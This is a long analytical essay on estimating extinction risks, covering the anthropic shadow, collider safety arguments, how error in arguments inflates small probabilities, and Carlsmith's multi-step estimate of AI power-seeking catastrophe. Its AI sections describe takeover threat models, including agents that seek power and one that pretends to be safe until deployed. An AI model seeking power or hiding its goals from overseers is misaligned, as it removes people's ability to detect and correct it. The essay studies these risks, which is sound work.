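The anthropic shadow, if it exists, matters most where researchers rely on the Earth's own record, and much less where they can look elsewhere. The rates of asteroid impacts come mainly from telescopes, and astronomers can count passing stars without knowing anything about the Earth's past. Supervolcanoes are more of a problem because all the evidence is in the ground, but even there the correction is large only if the eruptions usually kill everyone. By the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, if half of all super-eruptions would have ended humanity, the true rate would be about twice the observed one. If only one in fifty would have, as Ord's figures imply, the true rate would be about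 2% higher than the observed one.

### Vacuum decay and the age of the Earth

Vacuum decay is the hardest natural risk to estimate from history. Physicists cannot rule out that empty space is in an unstable state and could drop into one of lower energy. If that happened anywhere, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. There would be no warning, because light from the event would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

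For most other planet-destroying events, Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the survivorship problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have affected us. If some exotic process often turned planets into black holes, for example, it would probably have happened to one of the other planets in the solar system. Their gravity shows that it has not happened in 4.6 billion years. This method fails for vacuum decay, because anyone close enough to see it would already be dead.

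So they used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Habitable planets had been forming for billions of years by then. If vacuum decay were frequent, planets that formed late would rarely last long enough to produce observers, and most observers would live on planets that formed early.

Suppose a region gets sterilized once every billion years on average, and observers take equally long to evolve on every planet. The region around a planet that formed two billion years before the Earth needs to last two billion years less, so it is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to last until observers appear. Tegmark and Bostrom applied this correction to a model of when habitable planets formed. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that factor is the same for every planet and cancels out.

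If the average time between sterilizing events were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would find that their planet formed as late as Earth or later. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded with 95% confidence that the average is longer than that. At 99% confidence the lower limit is 1.6 billion years, and at 99.9% it is 1.1 billion, which corresponds to a risk below about 1 in 11 million per century. They expected that better modelling of the planets might shift the limits somewhat but would not overturn them.

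Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that the argument works only for hazards that can act before a planet forms. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so a high rate of impacts would not make it more likely that we live on a planet that formed early. Vacuum decay can wipe out a region at any time, including before its planets form. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes, and they use the planet argument for vacuum decay and other evidence for the remaining hazards.

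The limit does not apply to anthropogenic risks, or to natural disasters that kill people without permanently sterilizing the planet.

### How long do observers take to appear?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limit against the survivorship objection. Early humans could not date fossils, so some further step, perhaps language, writing or science, had to happen before anyone could study the species' history. If that step always takes a very long time, anyone able to study their species' history is guaranteed to find a long one.

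They tried four models of the step:

- It happens by chance, with the same probability every year.
- It happens by chance, but becomes more probable over time, for instance as populations grow.
- It needs several chance developments in sequence.
- It takes a fixed amount of time, with no chance involved.

In each model, they assumed that humanity had reached the step and asked what its 200,000 years of survival added to that.

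The constant-chance model barely changes the limit. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limit at a relative likelihood of 0.1 rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 per year. The stricter limit rises by about a fifth.

A high natural extinction rate would not explain humanity's long history, even among the few species lucky enough to survive. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years and typically take a million years to develop science. Nearly all of them would die out first. The rare successes would be species that developed science unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a far shorter history behind them than the 200,000 years that human scientists find.

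The models with a rising chance or several developments give similar results as long as an early start remains possible. With two developments in the example above, the survivors' typical history is about 2,000 years, still far too short.

The fixed-time model weakens or removes the limit because it rules out early observers. If the step always takes exactly 195,000 years, every species that completes it has survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years of humanity's survival are evidence about the extinction rate. The limit then rises to about 1 in 2,200 per year, or 4.5% per century. If the step takes the full 200,000 years, there is no limit. The rising-chance and several-development models approach the same result when their settings make early observers almost impossible.

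Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. To reconcile an extinction rate at their most cautious limit with a history of about 200,000 years, the several-development model needs 16 developments in a row, and gives less than one chance in a trillion that they would all happen within 10,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure. They also cite archaeological evidence that signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could vary by more than 100,000 years within one species, it was probably not fixed. This is only modest evidence, because art is a much earlier development than carbon dating.

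### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this correction was never needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, and that researchers who worry about the shadow have left this evidence out.

Thomas's main example is a simplified world of supervolcanoes, close to the one that Ćirković and colleagues used. In each generation there is an unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives many generations in, counts the eruptions in the geological record to estimate how likely they are. Thomas argues that Jack should expect the true rate to be close to the rate he sees, just as he would when estimating a coin's bias from a long series of flips.

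In the earlier example, an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. If Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, he might compare two possible rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11. Given that life survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But life was about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods at the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin flips would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same amount.

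The two effects cancel exactly, and Thomas explains why with an analogy. A man flips a coin repeatedly, and each time it lands heads there is some chance that his dog barks. The dog never barks. Before the man counts the heads, the silence is evidence that there were few of them. Once he has counted them, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Eruptions correspond to heads, and fatal eruptions to barks. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how likely they are from the fact that none was fatal.

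Jack could not have existed if an eruption had ended life on Earth, whereas the man with the dog would have been there either way. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot hurt her. She studies the same record as Jack, but she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. Nobody would tell Jill to adjust her estimate for an anthropic shadow. But Jack and Jill know the same facts about the Earth, and they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes.

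A common analogy suggests that survival is not evidence of low natural risk. If a fishing net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish doesn't show how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that the analogy leaves out the relevant evidence, because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, while the survival of life depends heavily on how often fatal eruptions happen.

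He applies the same correction to the earlier papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the fact that humans became observers as background and asked what the long record added to it. But humans had to survive to become observers, so the fact that they did is also evidence against a high extinction rate. When all the evidence is included, all four models give the original limit. Even if observers always need 195,000 years to emerge, humanity's survival through those years is still evidence.

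Our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. For vacuum decay, the simple calculation from that figure gives an average time between events of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% confidence level. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was 2.5 billion years, weaker than it needed to be because they tried to avoid the anthropic shadow.

### The dispute since 2024

No direct reply to Thomas seems to have appeared in a journal by late 2026, and most of the discussion has taken place online. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made Thomas's main point, that the two effects cancel, using the example of a planet where catastrophes might turn the sky green instead of killing everyone.

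The answer depends on whether people can learn anything from surviving when they could not have observed the alternative. In Crisford's example, you play Russian roulette with a gun picked at random from two, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and you survive. If you learn nothing from surviving, you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But people who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the more dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, who defended the opposite view in the comments, later wrote that he no longer endorsed his arguments.

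The longest discussion of Thomas's paper began with a forum post of the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024). One commenter there tested whether the paper's result depends on a particular theory of how to reason about one's own existence. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, with even odds, and the world lasts at most two years. An observer in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Both leading theories give this answer, although they disagree in other cases about how much weight to give to worlds with many observers. A full-strength anthropic shadow would require the observer to stay at 50%, and the commenter did not think anyone defends a theory that implies this.

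Another commenter preferred not to adjust the probabilities and to reason only about which actions would turn out best. That approach also leads to acting as though the risk is low, so the choice between the two makes little practical difference.

The best remaining defence of the shadow is that if the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets, some observers will survive however dangerous planets are. The existence of observers is then little evidence about the danger. Crisford found that this argument can restore the shadow, but only for people who regard themselves as a random pick from observers at the same point in their planet's history. If they also include observers from earlier times, their survival is again evidence about the risk. It is also unclear what "the same point" would mean for aliens.

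Recent work on related questions makes such a narrow choice harder to defend. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, study what we can learn from the Earth about life elsewhere, and recommend using all the available evidence. They find that which observers are included does not affect the main conclusions as long as the group is large enough. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that nothing in this kind of inference is specific to observers, which is close to Thomas's point about the dog.

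Philosophers have not settled the wider question. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) lists a serious objection to its own argument, which is that the existence of life should be a starting assumption instead of evidence. Before Thomas's paper came out, Turchin (2022) argued in *A Pin and a Balloon* that the shadow could shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. Turchin still thought we probably had at least millions of years left, barring human actions that might set off an overdue catastrophe.

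Thomas has the stronger argument, mainly because his opponents have to treat Jack and Jill differently even though both know the same things about volcanoes. The dispute makes little difference to the limit on human extinction, which is unchanged if Thomas is right. Even if he is wrong, the limit roughly holds unless observers almost never appear early.

### Early humans and modern civilization

Baum raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. The limit holds only if the danger has not grown. The hazards have probably stayed much the same, because it would be an odd coincidence if they had become worse just as civilization appeared. But humanity has changed enormously, and events that early humans would hardly have noticed could do great damage today.

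Solar storms are his clearest example. A large one disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and there is evidence of even stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. Estimates of how often storms the size of the 1859 one occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, so humanity has lived through at least hundreds of them. Nearly all of them did practically no harm, because there were no power grids, satellites or pipelines to damage. Surviving them therefore doesn't show whether a society that depends on electricity could cope.

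The record is a poor guide to disease too, since a germ that killed an isolated band of hunter-gatherers might have left no archaeological trace. Eruptions can also do damage that has little to do with their size. The modest Icelandic eruption of 2010 stopped air travel across northern Europe, and a larger one near Taiwan could interrupt much of the world's supply of computer chips.

Solar storms could also set off an accidental nuclear war, as Baum fears asteroids could. One in 1967 interfered with American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space prompted some military reaction.

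He says some of these risks may be large but does not claim to know how large. Researchers therefore need to study how each hazard would affect the modern world instead of dismissing it because humanity has survived this long.

The objection is strongest for the collapse of civilization. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Applying the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to that record gives an upper limit of about 2.3% per century, and counting all 10,000 years is generous, since farming villages were not much like the modern world. Counting only the two hundred years of industrial society would give a limit of 68% per century. The record is too short to provide a useful limit, so these figures are not evidence that collapse is likely.

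The limit is much more reliable for extinction. Baum accepts that, given humanity's long history, natural hazards that nobody could survive are unlikely to be frequent. A nearby stellar explosion might be impossible to survive, and vacuum decay would be, but modern life doesn't make either more likely. A hazard that some people could survive should be less likely to wipe out eight billion people spread over every inhabited continent than a small population in Africa. Exceptions include a disease that spreads by air travel or an asteroid that sets off a nuclear war. A future society in which nobody knew how to farm without machines might also be more fragile than its ancestors. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if such a risk were more than twice their limit, most of it would have to come from human circumstances, making it partly anthropogenic.

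How much the difference between extinction and collapse matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Baum notes that Ord and Bostrom expect a full recovery in most cases, while a more detailed study he contributed to was less optimistic. Suppose, for illustration, that natural hazards have a 1% chance of causing a collapse this century and that one collapse in ten would be permanent. The existential risk from this alone would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Ord's figure for all natural hazards but a hundredth of his figure for AI. The survival of early humans could not rule out a risk of this kind.

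## Can a very small calculated probability be taken at face value?

Some estimates of natural risks are very small. Salotti, for example, puts the risk from giant asteroids in the next century at less than 1 in 140 billion. A calculation like that has many steps, and the chance of a mistake in at least one of them is surely much higher than 1 in 140 billion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Suppose scientists calculate that some catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. That is really the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, because they cannot allow for a mistake they don't know they have made. The overall probability comes from a standard rule:

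P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given". P(X|A) is the scientists' figure of one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first half of the sum is then just under one in a billion, and the second half is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

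The same applies if they conclude that the catastrophe is impossible. Then P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) is still one in a million.

Nobody disputes the formula. The two figures of 1 in 1,000 are another matter.

### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues start with retracted papers, which journals have formally withdrawn. They cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. More recent data fall within that range. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that the retraction rate had doubled about every five and a half years since 1992.

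Retraction rates are a poor measure of error, though. Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. But Venturini and colleagues note that large studies attribute most biomedical retractions to misconduct, which is of little use in estimating how often honest astronomers make calculation errors.

The evidence for physics is better. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to see how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, this would happen about 6 times in 10 million. It happened in 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics and 3.3% in nuclear physics. Some of the causes were hard to foresee. For the first five years of one large collider at CERN, the European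 particle physics laboratory, nobody realised that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing its magnets. Bailey studied measurements, not whole arguments, but the results are good reason to be suspicious of very small stated chances of error, even in the hard sciences.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can fail separately. The theory is the general science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies it to a particular problem, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation is the arithmetic and the software. If calculation errors have nothing to do with the other two, then

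P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity isn't exactly right, but it is accurate enough for most asteroids. Suppose the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the model 1 in 100 and the calculation 1 in 1,000. The whole argument then has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed, and nearly all of that comes from the model, so checking the arithmetic again would barely reduce it.

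Theories, models and calculations have all failed in practice. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include heating by radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program calculated in imperial units and another expected metric.

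Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation step. They base this on hospitals, where staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong although lives depend on them, and assume that risk analysts do better, but not enormously better. A single error can also invalidate other work that depends on it, as happened recently in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. One of the three contained a sign error, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

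The forum post *Advancing Certainty* answers this kind of evidence in general terms. It argues that doubt about a model needs reasons of its own, and that "science has been wrong before" is not enough, because scientists have since found Kelvin's mistake and know to avoid it. This is partly right, but Kelvin also knew about his predecessors' mistakes and still made a new one.

### The collider safety reports

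Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision might set off vacuum decay, create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

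The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can reach. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun. For vacuum decay the margin is even larger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add 2 × 10^11, so they put the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10^−36.

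The comparison has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth keeps moving very fast and might fly straight out the other side, whereas a collider's beams meet head-on and could leave something dangerous almost at rest. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues filled the gap with a series of arguments:

- Small black holes should evaporate at once, through a process that most physicists accept but nobody has directly observed.
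- If they did not evaporate, those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here.
- If they were stable and had no charge, very dense stars would have stopped them, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

The last argument could not rely on neutron stars, the densest candidates. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays below LHC energies. The physicists therefore had to use white dwarfs, which are less dense, and only some of those were suitable. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns".

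Ord and colleagues admired this layered approach, because a later argument can still work if an earlier one fails. They were more critical of a 1999 analysis by the physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, which put the strangelet risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated limit.

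Their example of an actual flaw is the survivorship problem, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The example is less convincing now, because if Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, the correction was unnecessary. Either the safety report or Tegmark and Bostrom's paper contains a mistake, but it may not be the safety report.

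*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a clearer mistake. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk that strangelets produced at RHIC would destroy the Earth. On cautious assumptions, the limit was about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's lifetime. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error", which is an odd description of a risk that high, and they removed the phrase after Kent criticised it.

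In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at what had gone wrong. If RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^−10,000, which is as good as zero. So the Moon's survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. (The same note corrects a figure in Kent's own paper that was wrong by a factor of two.)

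Kent also stressed that these are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone should ask whether a risk that large would be acceptable. The limit from Dar and colleagues was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which is 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

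Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LHC safety report "should not be the final word", though not that the LHC was dangerous. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would most likely have produced none.

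### Can error lower the risk, and can doubt ever end?

An estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high, although Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can, in general, overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times the original estimate.

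Allowing for error lowers a very high probability instead of raising it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Anyone who suspects a bug in the model should be much less confident than that.

A second objection is that every argument might be flawed, including any argument offered to remove this doubt. Ord and colleagues reply that further arguments can reduce the doubt without eliminating it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000.

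Independent arguments are hard to find, however. Kent points out that physicists need theory to turn the Moon's survival into a limit on the risk, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument at once. If two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail cannot be lower than 1 in 10,000, however good they are otherwise. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, similarly argue that calculated rates of damage to nuclear reactor cores are too low, because the calculations cannot account for links between the events that start an accident and the systems meant to stop it. Nuclear engineers can at least compare their calculations with the accident record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts 3 to 5 cases of core damage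 in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000.

Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take an estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the estimate should be one in a million still raises the overall probability to about one in 10 million.

### How likely is disaster if the argument is flawed?

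The thousandfold increase in the original example depends on a number that Ord and colleagues assumed. The table varies only P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and keeps the one in a billion estimate and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
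| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

So the correction can be enormous or zero. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate, and their formula does not help to choose it.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding the flaw returns people to the probability they would have assigned without the argument, which may already be very low. In the lottery example from *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, you might have misunderstood how the draw works, or it might be fixed, but you have no more reason to think it is fixed in favour of Bob than of anyone else. His chance of winning is therefore tiny even if your reasoning was wrong.

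One commenter on the post argued that the theories in which the LHC could make black holes also predict that those black holes evaporate, and that if the theories are nonsense, most likely no black holes form at all. Jaffe and colleagues make a similar argument about strangelets. People can invent assumptions under which the survival of the Moon and stars wouldn't show that RHIC is safe, but those assumptions don't make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet.

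Ord and colleagues rely on much the same idea when they explain why their argument does not forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a plausible way that dropping it could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists mentioned a figure of 10^−40 in a talk. Ord and colleagues are right that the LHC report could not justify a figure like that. But they are probably too quick to treat 0.15% as a bold assumption, because most ways for a safety argument to be wrong do not involve the end of the world.

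The probability of a flaw and the probability of disaster given a flaw must also use the same definition of "flaw". If it means any serious error, flaws are fairly common, but most have no effect on whether the planet survives. If it means only an error that hides a real danger, the chance of disaster given a flaw is high, but such flaws must be much rarer than retractions. Combining the frequency from the first definition with the chance of disaster from the second would exaggerate the risk.

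### Natural hazards and AI

For natural hazards, humanity's long survival limits how far a calculation could understate the risk. It puts the likely upper limit at about 1 in 870 per century, without relying on astronomers' calculations. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that those calculations are flawed for some cosmic hazard, allowing for that possibility adds at most about 1 in 870,000 per century to the estimated risk. The survival record is a useful check because it rests on fossils, which have very little in common with telescope surveys, so one mistake is unlikely to affect both. But it doesn't confirm an estimate of one in a billion, which is about a million times lower than the limit.

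A 5% estimate of the risk from AI falls to 4.995% with the two 1 in 1,000 figures from the original example. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is too low for an argument about a technology without precedent. Suppose the chance is 50%. The estimate falls to 2.5% if there is no danger when the argument is flawed, but rises to 12.5% if there is then a 20% danger, perhaps for reasons the argument missed. With a 90% chance of a flaw and no danger otherwise, the estimate is 0.5%. To reduce it to one in a million, still assuming no danger if the argument is flawed, someone would have to give the argument only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being sound.

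This holds only if 5% is the right probability when the argument is sound. A critic may say that the argument supports no such number, and the formula can't resolve that objection. The correction also shouldn't be applied to a figure that already includes it. Ord's 10% for AI is his overall credence, so it should already reflect his doubts about his own reasoning, and discounting it for them again would count them twice.

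*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and argues that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement. That is fair, but the lack of a better option does not make rough estimates more accurate.

Colliders are unusual among new technologies because cosmic rays had already produced very similar collisions in nature. Advanced AI has no such natural record to limit how wrong a risk estimate could be in either direction. If a company calculated that its system had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the possibility of an error in the calculation would matter far more than the calculated figure. But the lack of a safety record is not evidence of danger, and a 5% estimate still needs its own argument.

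## How have the probabilities of AI catastrophe been constructed?

Every published probability of an AI catastrophe depends on judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources with numerical estimates of threats to humanity. About 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

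Some ways of using judgement are better than others. Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on how well they use the available evidence and handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply them, and how useful the results are. Five of the ten are most relevant here.

| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
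| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Asteroid researchers can use the first method because astronomers had already built detailed models of near-Earth objects, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development. The better methods also tend to be expensive, and Baum replied that higher-quality analyses would need large investments. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve both. One easy improvement is for researchers to practise judging how uncertain they are. Most people can learn this in a few hours with free tools, but few of those who had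 published estimates mentioned any such training.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the risk into steps and gave each one a probability.

His argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. These are the "advanced agents" in the table.

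| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
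| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the middle column assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, Carlsmith gave humanity a 40% chance of losing power if AI agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%.

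Step 3 is the most technical. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an agent that would never seek power in any situation. But an agent only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers might get a long way by training it against every visible attempt to gain power. An agent could still pretend to be safe until people started using it. Carlsmith thought this was possible, but he also thought it was a fairly specific kind of behaviour that developers would be looking out for.

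At step 4, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. At step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. He admitted he had not thought much about step 6.

None of these reasons leads to a particular number. Carlsmith acknowledged this, calling the total "highly-unstable" and reporting that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

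### Problems with multiplying steps

Carlsmith also discussed several ways a long chain can mislead. One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI agents have done a trillion dollars of damage, then safety tests, company managers and regulators have presumably all failed already. A forecaster who still pictures today's world will underestimate the probability of step 5.

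The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who is reluctant to assign any step more than 90% will give ten practically certain steps a combined probability of about 35%. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. For example, people might build dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also leaves out the risk of people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

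Multiplying a chain of probabilities can produce widely different estimates, even when there is more evidence for each step than for AI. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute about the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a global pandemic. Both sides used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that the infection then escapes. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

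### What has changed since 2021

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate steps. His original figures for the first two steps are now out of date. Forecasts of general AI made in late 2026 mostly range from the next few years to around 2040, so 65% by 2070 looks much too low. Companies already compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which leaves little doubt about the incentives. If the first two steps are treated as certain and the other four figures stay the same, his original total rises to 9.9%.

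That isn't an up-to-date estimate, because the later figures depend on when advanced agents arrive. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope at step 3 was that 50 years is a long time to work on the problem. If the agents arrive by 2030, researchers will have had fewer than ten of those years, and another 40 will remain before 2070 for something to go wrong. But researchers can now test real agents instead of imaginary ones. No AI system has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, so steps 4 to 6 are still forecasts.

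### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They want people who think AI is safe to explain how humanity survives, and they find four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
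- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The calculation therefore multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues apply this calculation to the views of several imaginary people.

| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
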